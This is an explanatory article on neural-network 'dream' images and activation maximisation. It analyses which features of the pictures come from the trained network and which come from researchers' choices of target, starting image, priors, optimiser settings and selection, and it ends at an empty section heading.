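# How much of a neural network's dream image comes from the network, and how much from the researchers' choices

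## What is a neural-network dream image, and who supplies its ingredients?

A dream image is a picture that a computer makes by changing an input, a little at a time, until some chosen part of a trained neural network responds strongly to it. The best-known examples date from 2015, when three people at Google published clouds and landscapes filled with animals, towers and pagodas. The name of their program, DeepDream, is now used for the whole genre. Researchers had been making such pictures since 2009 to find out what the numbers inside a network respond to, a practice they call feature visualisation. For that purpose, the source of a picture's content matters. A pagoda is evidence about the network if it appears because of what the network learned, but it is weaker evidence, or evidence of something else, if it appears because somebody chose a photograph with a suggestive horizon.

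### What goes on inside an image classifier

Most of these networks are image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph as a grid of numbers and output a score for each category in a fixed list. The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) takes in pictures of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 155,000 numbers. It outputs a thousand scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

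The layers lie between the input and the output. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the totals, such as replacing every negative total with zero. Each resulting number is a unit, and its value for a given picture is its activation. In a convolutional network, the kind behind nearly all the early dream images, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture, producing a copy of the same unit at every position. Together, these copies form a channel. The fifth layer of the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13 activations, and their software displays every map as a small grey picture while a webcam runs. One channel brightens wherever a human, cat or lion face appears, although "face" is not among the network's thousand classes.

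The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand. AlexNet, the classifier on which that network is closely modelled, has 60 million trained parameters, and training sets them using gradients. A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast some result would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. During training, the pictures stay fixed and the program adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the classifications.

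### Activation maximisation

A dream image comes from the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The weights stay frozen and the picture moves. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed this at the Université de Montréal under the name activation maximisation. If a(x) is the activation of a chosen unit for an image x, the aim is to find

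x* = arg max a(x),

the image for which the activation is highest. Nobody can try every image, so the program climbs. It starts from some image, computes the gradient ∂a/∂x, which says for every pixel value whether raising it would raise the activation and by how much, and takes a small step in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

Here η is the step size. The program repeats the step until the activation stops rising much or until it reaches a set number of steps. For all but the simplest units, the activation has many local peaks, and the procedure finds one near its starting point, which may not be the highest.

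Even the simplest unit requires a choice by the researchers. A first-layer unit, before any rule is applied to its total, computes a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every image. Without a limit, the search would keep adding w, increasing the picture's contrast and the unit's response without ever reaching a maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore allowed only images of a fixed overall magnitude, ‖x‖ = ρ. The image that maximizes the response, x*, is then exactly proportional to w, so its pattern comes entirely from the network's weights. Its contrast is determined by ρ, which the researchers set to the average magnitude of the images in their data.

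Their experiments were small by later standards, using 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. For each unit, they ran nine searches, each starting from random pixel values between 0 and 1, and kept the result with the highest activation. They also tried limiting the pixels in the finished digit pictures to the range that real pixels can take, found that this "produced worse results", and dropped the limit. That was reasonable for people who wanted something like a filter, but it was also a judgement about how the pictures ought to look.

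*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The method reached the general public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka on Google's research blog. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller describes how Alexander Mordvintsev wrote the first version in his Zurich flat after waking in the small hours of 18 May, and how the pictures then spread through Google's internal network. The same team released its code two weeks after the public post.

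### Choosing what to maximise

The researcher chooses the quantity a(x), called the target, which need not be a single unit. Choosing a target amounts to choosing what to ask about the network. The table below follows the usual options set out in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017).

| Target | Quantity to raise | What the researcher wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | The activation at one position of one channel | Which pattern, at this spot in the picture, drives this number up? |
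| A channel | The activations of that channel at all positions | Which pattern drives it up wherever it occurs? |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer | What does this layer already respond to here, and what would more of it look like? |
| A class score before softmax | The raw score for one class | What counts as evidence for this class? |
| A class probability after softmax | The score relative to all the others | What makes this class win? |

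The channel target, which Olah and colleagues used for most of their pictures, rewards repetition because a second copy of the pattern elsewhere in the frame raises the total. In a picture full of eyes, the eyes may therefore come from the network, while the target may explain why there are so many.

DeepDream's layer target is half the sum of the layer's squared activations, ½Σaᵢ². *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), correctly describes this as activating all the units of a layer at once, but the squaring gives the units unequal influence. The gradient is Σaᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x, so each unit influences the picture in proportion to how active it already is, and a unit at zero has no influence. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook in which Google's code circulated, implements this in one line by setting the gradient at the layer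 equal to the layer's own activations. Mordvintsev and colleagues put the instruction informally as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" With this target, the researcher chooses the layer, and the starting picture and the network's weights together determine which of its units dominate.

The two class targets differ by a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes and a picture scores 2 on each, so every class has a probability of one third. If the picture changes so that the other two scores fall to −3, the probability of the first class rises to about 99 per cent, although its own score is still 2. A search for high probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding any for the target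 class. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximising raw scores. They also tried maximising probabilities and found the results "not visually prominent".

Researchers still disagree about whether to maximize the raw score or the probability. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking pictures from raw scores but doubted the standard explanation, and suggested that softmax may simply make the optimization harder. Nguyen and colleagues defend using the probability. An image made to raise the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, sometimes even higher, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is particular to hartebeests. This argument seems right, and it does not conflict with the preference for raw scores. Raw scores suit researchers who want to know what a class looks like to the classifier, while probabilities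 suit those who want to know what sets the class apart. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference between the pictures comes from what the researchers wanted to know.

### Why low layers give strokes and high layers give objects

The choice of layer has the most visible effect. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that targeting lower layers tends to cover a photograph with strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while targeting higher layers tends to produce complex shapes and whole objects.

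Units in higher layers can respond to more complex patterns because each layer builds on the one below. A first-layer unit in a convolutional network computes a weighted sum over one small patch of the picture, so it can match only one simple pattern, usually an edge at some angle or a blob of colour. A second-layer unit takes its inputs from several first-layer units at neighbouring positions, so it covers a larger patch and can respond to a combination, such as two edges that meet in a corner. A few layers further up, a unit covers much of the picture and can depend on an arrangement of parts. Yosinski and colleagues displayed optimised images for eight layers and found edges and corners in the lower layers and wheels, eyes, faces and bottles in the higher ones. The images also varied more between runs in higher layers.

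Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeated the exercise on newer networks. In MobileNet, a compact convolutional classifier, they describe edges and fine gratings in the early layers, then honeycombs, grids and spirals, then textures resembling fur and eyes. They also found a progression in a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. Its first two layers produced dots and stripes, and by the fifth the patterns were more organised. All of these findings rest on people's descriptions of the pictures, so the details deserve some caution. The general trend is hard to doubt, because it has turned up so often and in networks of such different design.

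The trend comes from the network's wiring and its weights. The wiring sets how large a patch of the image a convolutional unit can cover, whatever the weights are. The weights determine what appears in that patch, such as a wheel.

### The list of ingredients

A finished dream image depends on at least eight things, including two not yet named, the prior and the optimiser settings. A prior is any assumption about what natural images look like that the researcher adds to the search, often as a penalty R(x), so that the program maximises a(x) − R(x). Without a prior, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit but has no recognisable content. Optimiser settings are the details of how the search runs, such as the step size, the number of steps and any random shifting of the image between steps.

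| Ingredient | Who supplies it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training computes them | The 60 million parameters of AlexNet |
| Wiring | The network's designers | Five convolutional layers, then three fully connected ones (Yosinski and colleagues) |
| Training data | The people who collected and labelled the photographs | 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes (Simonyan and colleagues) |
| Target | The researcher | One layer in the middle of Google's GoogLeNet classifier (*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*) |
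| Starting image | The researcher | A photograph of the sky (*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*) |
| Prior | The researcher | A penalty on large pixel values (Simonyan and colleagues) |
| Optimiser settings | The researcher | 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 (Olah and colleagues) |
| Selection of results | The researcher | Four combinations of settings kept out of 300 (Yosinski and colleagues) |

"The network" means the weights and the wiring together. People designed the wiring, but they did so to classify photographs, before anyone thought of a particular dream image.

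Training data are a boundary case. People chose them, and their effect can be large. One of Google's networks, for example, produced dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. But during the search the data affect the image only through the weights, so it makes sense to count their effect as the network's. The exception is when a researcher feeds something from the data directly into the search or the display, which makes the effect part of the researcher's choices. Erhan and colleagues took ρ from their data. Olah and colleagues measured how colours vary together in the training set and built that into the way their search moves. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, because they had subtracted that average from every photograph before training. Any region that the search left unchanged will therefore show the average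 ImageNet photograph.

Some optimiser settings are only engineering details, but others determine how strong the dream effect is. The DeepDream notebook divides each gradient by its average size before taking a step, so every step changes the pixel values by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, however strongly the layer responds to the picture. By default it takes ten steps at each of four sizes of the picture, forty in all. The vividness of a DeepDream picture therefore reflects settings that someone chose and doesn't measure how strongly the network responded to the photograph. The line between a setting and a prior is not always clear. Olah and colleagues changed the coordinates in which their search moves, which made it faster and the pictures less noisy, but they could not tell whether they had only sped up the search or had also changed which local maximum it reached.

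Selection is the hardest ingredient for a viewer to see. Yosinski and colleagues reviewed images from 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. They describe the images in their survey of the eight layers as "hand picked to showcase the diversity and interpretability of the visualizations". They also published one image for every channel of all five convolutional layers, so readers can check how typical the chosen images are. Many dream images are published without such a supplement.

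### "Purely the result of the neural network"

This list contrasts with a claim in the 2015 post by Mordvintsev and colleagues. After showing what DeepDream does to photographs, they describe running it repeatedly on its own output, zooming in slightly each time. They add that one can start from random noise, "so that the result becomes purely the result of the neural network". The post then shows six intricate images full of architecture, made with a network that an MIT laboratory had trained on photographs of places.

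This is partly right. Neither random noise nor a zoom contains arches, so if arches appear, the network's weights are the only plausible source of the knowledge of what an arch looks like. The authors were contrasting these images with the photographs higher up the page, where a reader could fairly suspect that the picture had supplied half the content.

But starting from noise only replaces the photograph with another starting image. The researchers still chose the layer, the step size, the shifts, the sizes at which to work, the amount of zoom and the six images to print. A prior matters too, since the authors explain a few paragraphs earlier in the post that growing a banana from noise "doesn't work very well" until one requires neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. When Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code in July, they told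 users they could choose the trained network and four other things: the image, the layers, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in.

Popular accounts credited the network with more than the engineers did. Miller calls Mordvintsev's first picture, a cat that sprouted extra eyes and dog-like features, "a vision of the world through the eyes of the machine". But Miller also reports that Mordvintsev chose the photograph, fed in only the part with the cat, and stopped the calculation partway through the layers.

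### What counts as a contribution

In this report, an ingredient's contribution to an image is what changes in the image when that ingredient changes and all the others stay fixed. This is the ordinary meaning from controlled trials, and we use it so that experiments can test what the network and the researcher each contribute.

The DeepDream notebook runs the procedure twice on the same photograph of the sky, with the same network and settings but a lower target layer the second time. The first run produces complex shapes, and the second produces edges and textures that the notebook compares to an impressionist painting. The difference comes from the choice of target, at least for this photograph and these two layers. Simonyan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they replaced raw scores with probabilities.

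Under this definition, contributions need not add up to a whole, because the ingredients act through one another. In the layer target, each unit's pull is its activation multiplied by its gradient, and both factors depend on the photograph and the weights together. Changing the photograph also changes which weights affect the picture. No split of the finished picture into 60 per cent network and 40 per cent photograph could be correct, for the same reason that a product of two numbers can't be split this way. An experiment can establish only how replacing one ingredient with another, under particular conditions, altered the picture.

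Attributing a change in the picture to one ingredient also requires ruling out chance. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise and the random shifts, can give different pictures, so the effect of any other ingredient has to be distinguishable from that variation. The amount of variation depends on the case. Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find that, with digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches, most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the results no longer agreed.

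Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a change in the picture. If a dog's head moves ten pixels to the left, nearly every pixel value in that region changes, but a viewer would describe the picture the same way. Adding a second pair of eyes to the head changes far fewer values, yet the viewer would mention the eyes first.

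## How much does the starting image decide?

The DeepDream notebook starts from a photograph of clouds, and the finished picture still shows the same sky with shapes added. How much the photograph affects the result depends on the search procedure as well as the network.

### DeepDream on a photograph

The photograph in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. The program first makes three smaller copies, each 1.4 times smaller than the last, so the smallest measures about 373 by 210 pixels. It begins with that one and takes ten steps, each of which goes as follows:

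1. Shift the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels in each direction.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the layer's activations. This is the forward pass.
3. Work backwards from the layer to find how each pixel value should change to raise the layer target.
4. Change the pixels in that direction by the fixed average of 1.5 and undo the shift.

After ten steps the program subtracts the small photograph from the result, leaving only what the steps added. It enlarges this difference 1.4 times, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph and takes ten more steps, repeating this up to full size. A unit covers a fixed number of pixels whatever the size of the picture, so a pattern that forms on the smallest copy ends up 2.7 times as large as the same pattern formed on the largest.

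The photograph therefore enters at full strength at all four sizes, while the additions are limited, so its composition survives. Forty steps of 1.5 can change the pixel values by an average of at most 60 out of 255, and only if every step changes them in the same direction.

### From a cloud to a bird

Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the process as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, units that respond to birds are slightly active, and the first step changes the pixels to make those units more active. On the next forward pass, they respond more strongly and have a greater effect on the pixels. This repeats until a detailed bird appears.

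A toy layer with two units shows how the loop works. Suppose one unit's activation is the amount of a bird pattern in the picture, the other's is the amount of a tower pattern, and the two patterns don't overlap. The gradient of half the sum of the squared activations then equals the activations, so a step of size η multiplies each amount by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a bird pattern that starts at 0.2 grows to about 9 after forty steps, while a tower pattern that starts at zero stays there. The notebook's fixed step size makes the growth steady instead of accelerating, but the tower still stays at zero. In a real network the patterns overlap, so strengthening one can activate units for another, and an object can appear that had no counterpart in the photograph.

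The Google team noticed that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. That fits the toy example, with the network supplying a stock of patterns and the photograph activating some of them in particular places. But these are impressions from selected pictures, and the team gave no counts. The post also draws on at least two networks, one trained mostly on animals and one on places, and does not specify which produced the towers.

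### When the start fades and when it stays

For a simple enough target, it is possible to calculate how much of the starting image is left after any number of steps. Take a single unit with activation w·x, and subtract a penalty λ|x|² on large pixel values, which is one of the simplest priors. The gradient of w·x − λ|x|² is w − 2λx, so each step gives

x(t+1) = (1 − 2ηλ)x(t) + ηw.

Each step multiplies what remains of the starting image by 1 − 2ηλ and adds a little of w, the pattern in the unit's weights. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9, so the starting image's weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, after ten steps and to about 0.005 after fifty. By then the image is almost exactly w/(2λ), and two different starting photographs would produce almost the same result.

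When λ = 0, the multiplier is 1, so the starting image stays at full strength while a growing amount of w is added to it. It becomes hard to see only when the added w is much larger than the starting image.

| Search, with η = 0.1 | Weight of the start after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One linear unit, penalty λ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| One linear unit, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| The toy DeepDream layer, no penalty | 2.6 | 117 |

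The last row gives the factor by which the trace of bird has grown. The DeepDream notebook clips pixel values to the displayable range but doesn't penalise them, so the lower two rows are closer to its behaviour than the first. The network's weights are the same in the first two rows, and whether the starting image survives depends entirely on λ, the step size and the number of steps, all of which the researcher sets.

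### Several peaks

Most targets are not linear, and for these, taking more steps may not remove the influence of the starting image. For example, if the picture is a single number x and the target is −(x² − 1)², the target has two equally high peaks, at 1 and −1, with a dip between them at 0. Its gradient is 4x(1 − x²), which is positive for x between 0 and 1 and negative between −1 and 0. With η = 0.1, a search that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.99 in ten steps and settles at 1, while one that starts at −0.1 settles at −1.

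Starts of 0.1 and 0.9 both end at 1, but starts of 0.1 and −0.1 end at different peaks, even though they are much closer together. Mathematicians call the set of starts that lead to one peak its basin of attraction. The start affects the final result only by determining which basin the search begins in.

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues listed three ways to deal with several peaks: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. Averaging looks risky because in the example the average of the two results is 0, the lowest point between them.

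The boundaries depend on more than the network. The change of coordinates in *Feature Visualization*, for example, leaves the peaks where they are but can stretch or shrink their basins, so the same noise image, target and network can lead to a different picture.

### Zooming in and starting again

In the notebook's version of the zoom-and-repeat procedure, the program runs DeepDream, crops the result to the middle 95 per cent of its width and height, and enlarges the crop to full size. It repeats these steps on the enlarged image, for a hundred rounds in all. The Google team write in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* that after some rounds "the original image becomes irrelevant", and that some patterns appear more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction".

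The starting image becomes irrelevant partly because each zoom keeps only the middle 95 per cent of the frame's width. The notebook displays the thirtieth frame, which comes after 29 zooms and covers the middle 23 per cent of the original width (0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23). The hundredth frame covers an area that was about six pixels wide and under four high in the photograph of the sky. Almost any procedure that magnified a picture this much and added new detail at every round would lose the original.

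The remark about basins is a claim about the network. If a few families of patterns attract the search from nearly any starting image, then the image after many rounds depends much more on the weights and the layer than on the original sky. But the notebook uses only one photograph of the sky and doesn't compare its hundredth frame with those from other photographs. Recurring patterns within one run are weaker evidence, since each frame is made from the one before.

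The recurring patterns also change with the target. The artist's page *Deepdream prototypes* (2015) describes animations made by zooming in while switching between layers. One lower layer brought out chalice-like bowls that the artist had seldom seen otherwise. The notebook can also add variety by using a second photograph as a "guide". For each position in the picture, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations match best, then changes the picture to move its activations towards those. Someone's choice of a flower photograph as the guide therefore changes the style of picture that the same network produces from the same sky.

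### Averages of photographs as starts

If the starting image determines which peak the search reaches, carefully chosen starts might reveal all the kinds of thing a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) propose this in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, where they call each kind a facet. A classifier's unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front seen from the car park. A single search may mix the two or miss one.

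Their method runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and records the 4,096 activations each one produces in a layer near the top. Two standard compression methods reduce these to 50 numbers and then to two, which serve as the photograph's coordinates on a flat map where similar photographs are close together. A clustering program divides the map into ten groups. For each group, the method averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, and starts activation maximisation from this blurry average instead of from noise.

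Images for the bell pepper unit included single red peppers on white, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Images for the "movie theater" unit showed rows of seats in an auditorium, and façades by day and by night. Those for the bow tie unit showed ties on a plain background, on people and on cats. The researchers found no noticeable facets in the two lowest layers, and from the third layer upwards the facets grew more different from each other.

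The facets may come from the averages rather than from the network, since the researchers started from an average of green pepper photographs and got an image of a green pepper. The paper has a good deal of evidence both for and against this.

Some of the evidence shows that starting from an average image can't force a facet on a unit. One cluster of photographs that activated the ostrich unit showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but the search that started from their average still produced ostriches. Searches that started from averages of stuffed or cut peppers produced whole peppers. For one unit in a hidden layer, the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from an average of human faces or cars. In these cases the starting image hardly mattered, as if the different starts all lay in a single wide basin.

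The fishing reel unit seems to me the most telling case, though the researchers mention it only in passing. In a side experiment, they started from single photographs and blends of two, rather than from averages of 15. When the starting image contained a fish lying on grass, the search for a higher "reel" score added more fish but no reels. The first fish could be left over from the photograph, but the extra ones required the network's weights. Fish evidently raise the unit's score, presumably because anglers photograph them together with reels.

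The results from the blends also fit the two-peak example. When the search started from a blend of two photographs, one of ostrich heads against blue sky and one of distant ostriches on a plain, it usually settled on one kind of scene or the other instead of merging them. The number of ostriches and other details differed from the photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues report that starting from averages of photographs gave much more natural colours than earlier methods, with backgrounds that were recognisably sky or water. They suggest that the average supplies the general colour layout and the search fills in the objects. They also consider another explanation, that an average of 15 photographs may still contain a faint copy of each, and the search recovers one or more of them. Some objects came out at a different size from the outlines in the average, which counts against this second explanation,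 but the researchers call their observations inconclusive.

The network labelled some of the "grocery store" pictures as custard apple or fig first, and as grocery store only second. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method found real facets, since many grocery photographs show rows of fruit. It may also mean that the fruit was already in the starting image and optimizing for the target did not remove it. Starting from the same fruit average but targeting an unrelated unit would help to decide between these explanations.

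Some facets appear without the use of averages. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes searches on a different classifier, Inception-V3, that began from random noise and ran for 10,000 steps. The canvas was 768 pixels square, about three and a half times the usual width. The lemon picture contained whole lemons and slices, some close up and some far away, and the screw picture showed screws from above and from the side. No photograph entered these searches, so the variety must have come through the weights. The larger canvas gave it room to appear in one picture, but the effect of canvas size is hard to separate from that of the number of steps because both changed together.

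I think the kinds of object come from the units in most of these cases, while the colours and arrangement depend a lot on the averages. The number of facets depends instead on the number of clusters, which the researchers set to ten. They say that finding the true number remains an open problem.

### What changes with the random seed

Most feature visualisation starts from noise, so the question is how much the result varies when only the random seed changes. In early work on small images, Erhan and colleagues found that most of nine random starts gave roughly the same pattern, and that the final activations were also close together. They wondered whether they had been lucky or whether the units really had something like a single peak.

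The most recent evidence comes from a less common kind of network, one that predicts the activity a brain scanner would record while someone watches a video. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for still images that raised the predicted activity of one brain region relative to the rest. They ran the search with five seeds for each of seven regions, taking 3,000 steps each time.

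The images differed mostly in geometry. All five searches for a region associated with motion produced sharp radial or diagonal streaks. The searches for a region associated with faces produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines in different arrangements. All five searches for a region associated with places produced straight parallel lines, and these images varied less than those for any other region. Bladon and Bent conclude that the seed changed the particular shapes but not the category.

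That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on their own description of 35 pictures, without a measure of how much the pictures differ. They also replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had ever produced, so that column is partly hand-picked. They disclose this and note that the clearest face did not have the highest activation. A researcher who keeps the run with the highest activation can therefore publish a different picture from one who keeps the most recognisable run.

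Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* reports six runs for each of eight classes, using the same noise image and settings, that gave similar but visibly different pictures. Bladon and Bent also saw runs with identical seeds diverge, and they trace this to their graphics processor's arithmetic. Such processors can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding. In the two-peak example, a rounding error could determine which peak a start very close to 0 reaches.

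### When all the seeds agree

Even when different seeds produce similar images, the unit may also respond to other patterns. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) show why in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*.

Their example is the complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. It responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, almost regardless of where the light and dark bands fall. In the model they used, the response stays above 80 per cent of its maximum wherever the bands are. But one position still produces the strongest response, and four out of six searches ended there. The pictures suggest that the cell is sensitive to position, when its insensitivity to position is the main thing to know about it.

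Random starts work better if the model cell responds equally to the bands in any position. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), which searches over three-dimensional shapes rather than flat images, reports that different seeds gave different band positions for such a cell. So a slope in the response that is too slight to matter much for what the cell does can still bring all the searches to the same position.

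One remedy is to make several pictures at once and reward them for being different. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues do this with a diversity term. For each picture they first compute a table of numbers called a Gram matrix. Its entry for channels i and j is

G(i,j) = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j],

summed over all positions x, y. It measures how strongly the two channels are active in the same places, and because of the sum it ignores where those places are. It therefore describes texture more than arrangement. Written out as a single list of numbers, vec(G), the matrices of two pictures a and b can be compared by the angle between them, and the diversity term is

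C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} [vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖].

A pair of pictures with the same texture contributes −2 to C, because the sum counts each pair twice, while a pair that activates entirely different channels contributes 0. The search maximises C together with the usual activations, which pushes the pictures toward different textures.

The diversity term can correct a mistaken reading of what a channel detects. For one channel in the middle of Google's GoogLeNet classifier, the ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs broadly supported this conclusion, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture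 happened to resemble dog fur.

They also warn that the pressure to make the pictures different can add things unrelated to the unit, such as eyes. An eye in one picture may be there only because it makes that picture different from the others. A picture without eyes is more informative, provided the activation is still high, because it shows that the channel can activate strongly without them.

Cadena and colleagues increase the pressure for variety in a set of pictures only as long as the average activation stays above 90 per cent of what the ordinary search reaches. They also push apart the two most similar pictures instead of raising the average difference, since two groups of near-copies can still have a high average difference.

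For the 256 units they tested in one layer of VGG-19, another image classifier, this increased the smallest difference between any two pictures by a factor of at least two, and in some cases a hundred. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave much smaller increases. The factor of a hundred is harder to interpret, because it is relative to the difference that random starts produced, and it will be huge wherever those starts gave nearly identical pictures. But even a factor of two means that, for every unit in that layer, the pictures could vary more than changing the seed had shown, with almost no loss of activation.

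## What do simple rules about natural images put into the picture?

Nearly every search described so far relied on some rule about how images should look, even if only a limit on contrast or a random shift between steps. Without such rules, a search usually ends in noise. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a search without them started from random pixels and raised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classified the finished picture as a bell pepper, but people can't recognise a pepper in it.

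### Why an unrestricted search gives noise

The noise consists mostly of high frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like the shading from a bright sky to dark ground, while the highest frequencies alternate from one pixel to the next. In photographs, the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones.

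A linear unit shows how faint noise can have a large effect. Suppose the unit adds up 155,000 pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising or lowering each pixel value by 1 at random, on a scale from 0 to 255, typically changes the activation by about 4. If each change instead has the same sign as that pixel's weight, the effects all add up and the activation rises by 1,550. The second change is as faint as the first, and it also looks like noise unless neighbouring weights have the same sign. A deep network isn't linear, but it responds to small changes almost as if it were, with the gradient in place of the weights.

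The same mechanism helps to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Nguyen and colleagues write that activation maximisation easily produces such images when it starts from a photograph. In their example, a network labels a barely altered picture of a school bus "ostrich".

According to *Feature Visualization*, the noise in dream images seems closely related to adversarial examples, though its causes are only partly understood. One likely cause is the checkerboard pattern that some layers create in the gradient when they reduce spatial resolution. Olah and colleagues also found that a long enough search tends to show some of what the unit detects in ordinary pictures, but noise still dominates the image.

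The noise comes from the network just as much as a dog's head does, so a rule that removes it removes something that activates the unit. The usual justification is that such patterns don't occur in photographs, so researchers learn little from them about what the unit does in normal use. That is a good reason to remove them, but it means the resulting image partly reflects an assumption about photographs.

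### Weak rules and strong rules

Olah and colleagues place the possible rules on a scale that runs from an unrestricted search, which produces adversarial noise, to one limited to choosing photographs from a dataset. Weak rules produce pictures that look unlike anything the network would process in use, while strong rules produce realistic pictures but can introduce misleading correlations.

Nguyen and colleagues give birds and branches as an example of such a correlation. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A rule that allows only realistic pictures has the same problem, because realistic pictures of birds often include branches. A weaker rule allows the search to produce a bird without a branch, if that is enough to activate the unit, but the result may not look much like a bird.

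Hand-made priors sit towards the weak end of this scale. Learned priors, which a second trained model supplies, sit towards the strong end.

### The weights multiplied by the prior

For a linear unit, it is possible to calculate how a prior combines with the weights. Suppose natural images vary around their average, which has already been subtracted, in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The table Σ, called the covariance, records how much each part of an image varies and how strongly each pair of parts varies together. Under this assumption, the penalty ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x measures how improbable an image x is. The search then maximises

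w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The gradient is w − Σ⁻¹x, and setting it to zero gives

x* = Σw.

The picture is the unit's weights filtered through the covariance of natural images.

Take a picture with just two parts, the amount of a low-frequency wave and the amount of a high-frequency one. Let the weights be w = (1, 5), so the unit is five times as sensitive to the high frequency. If the variances in natural images are 100 and 1, and the two amounts vary independently, then

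x* = (100 × 1, 1 × 5) = (100, 5).

The low-frequency wave is now twenty times as strong as the high-frequency one, even though the high-frequency wave is stronger in the weights. Someone who saw only this picture would probably conclude that the unit responds to broad shading.

That conclusion is wrong about the weights. A picture in the proportions of w, with the same overall contrast, would activate the unit about four times as strongly, at 510 instead of 125. But the conclusion is a reasonable description of what happens with photographs. The low frequency has a standard deviation of 10 and a weight of 1, so it typically moves the activation by 10. The high frequency has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 5, so it typically moves it by 5. If photographs really followed this distribution, the average of all photographs that give the unit any particular above-average activation would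 have the same pattern as Σw.

The formula also shows how correlations can make the picture misleading. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for birds and 0 for branches, both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Then Σw = (1, 0.8), so the picture contains a branch almost as strong as the bird, although the branch has no effect on the unit. The picture is an accurate guide to which photographs activate the unit, but a misleading one to what in them activates it.

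For a linear unit, making the penalty λ times as strong gives Σw/λ, which changes the image's contrast but not its pattern. The kind of prior therefore matters more than its strength. In a deep network, the strength also matters because changing the contrast can affect which units are active.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about penalties in general. Maximising a unit's activation minus a weighted penalty, a(x) − λR(x), is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as an implied prior, even if the researchers added the penalty only to remove noise. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the resulting image mixes what the unit responds to with what the penalty favours.

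They add that the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, with no target, the most probable image under the Gaussian prior is x = 0, the average photograph, which is a blur that hardly any real photograph resembles. A picture can therefore be highly probable under a prior about natural images and still look unnatural.

### What each rule adds or removes

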